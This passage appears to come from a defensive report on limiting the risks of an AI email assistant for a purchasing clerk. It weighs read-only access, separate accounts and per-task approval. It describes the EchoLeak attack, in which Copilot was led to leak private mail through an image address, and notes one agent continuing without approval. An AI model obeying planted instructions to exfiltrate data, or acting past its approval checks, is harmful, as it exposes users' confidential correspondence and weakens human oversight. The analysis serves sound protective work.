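| Read-only access | Get summaries, answers and suggested replies | Data leaks through a web request, or a summary is wrong |
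| Separate accounts | Use the assistant on selected mail | An attacker gets the selected mail, or she forwards too much |
| Approval by task | Use most features, with interruptions | She approves a harmful action out of habit |

A list of approved tools works best against shadow AI. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. This suggests that offering a good tool could reduce secret use, although the survey didn't test that. A poor tool might make little difference, especially since 72% of PagerDuty's respondents thought they understood AI for their job better than the team managing it. Approving a tool also doesn't by itself protect it from planted instructions.

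With read-only access, inbox assistants might still save most of the time they have been shown to save. In Microsoft's experiment, Copilot could summarise threads, flag messages that needed a reply, answer questions and draft text. Dillon and colleagues don't list sending email among its abilities, so the 1.3 hours saved probably didn't depend on it. The clerk could copy a suggested reply into Gmail and send it herself.

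But read-only access wouldn't necessarily remove 90% of the risk. EchoLeak got Copilot to read private data and put it in an image address, without Copilot having to send any email. To prevent that kind of theft, the firm would have to limit the assistant's outgoing requests, including the images and links in its answers. It should also check whether the assistant's token still allows it to send email.

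Separate accounts help protect the years of quotes and contracts in the clerk's mailbox. The firm could create a new purchasing address for current suppliers and connect the assistant only to that account. A successful attack, or a stolen token, would then expose only a few months of correspondence. The clerk would lose some useful comparisons with old prices and have to keep the two mailboxes apart. For web research, she could use a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to anything.

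Approval by task is the most flexible option, but products differ in how well they support it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet continued on its own once a user had started it. An employer would have to check each product's current version, since these settings can change.

Human approval can become a weaker safeguard when AI produces more work. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, the number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so the lighter review may have done little harm there. But an attacker who wants the clerk to approve a bad email would benefit if she had to check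 twice as many drafts. Her employer could let the assistant sort newsletters without asking, so that she can concentrate on messages that contain a price, an attachment or a new recipient.
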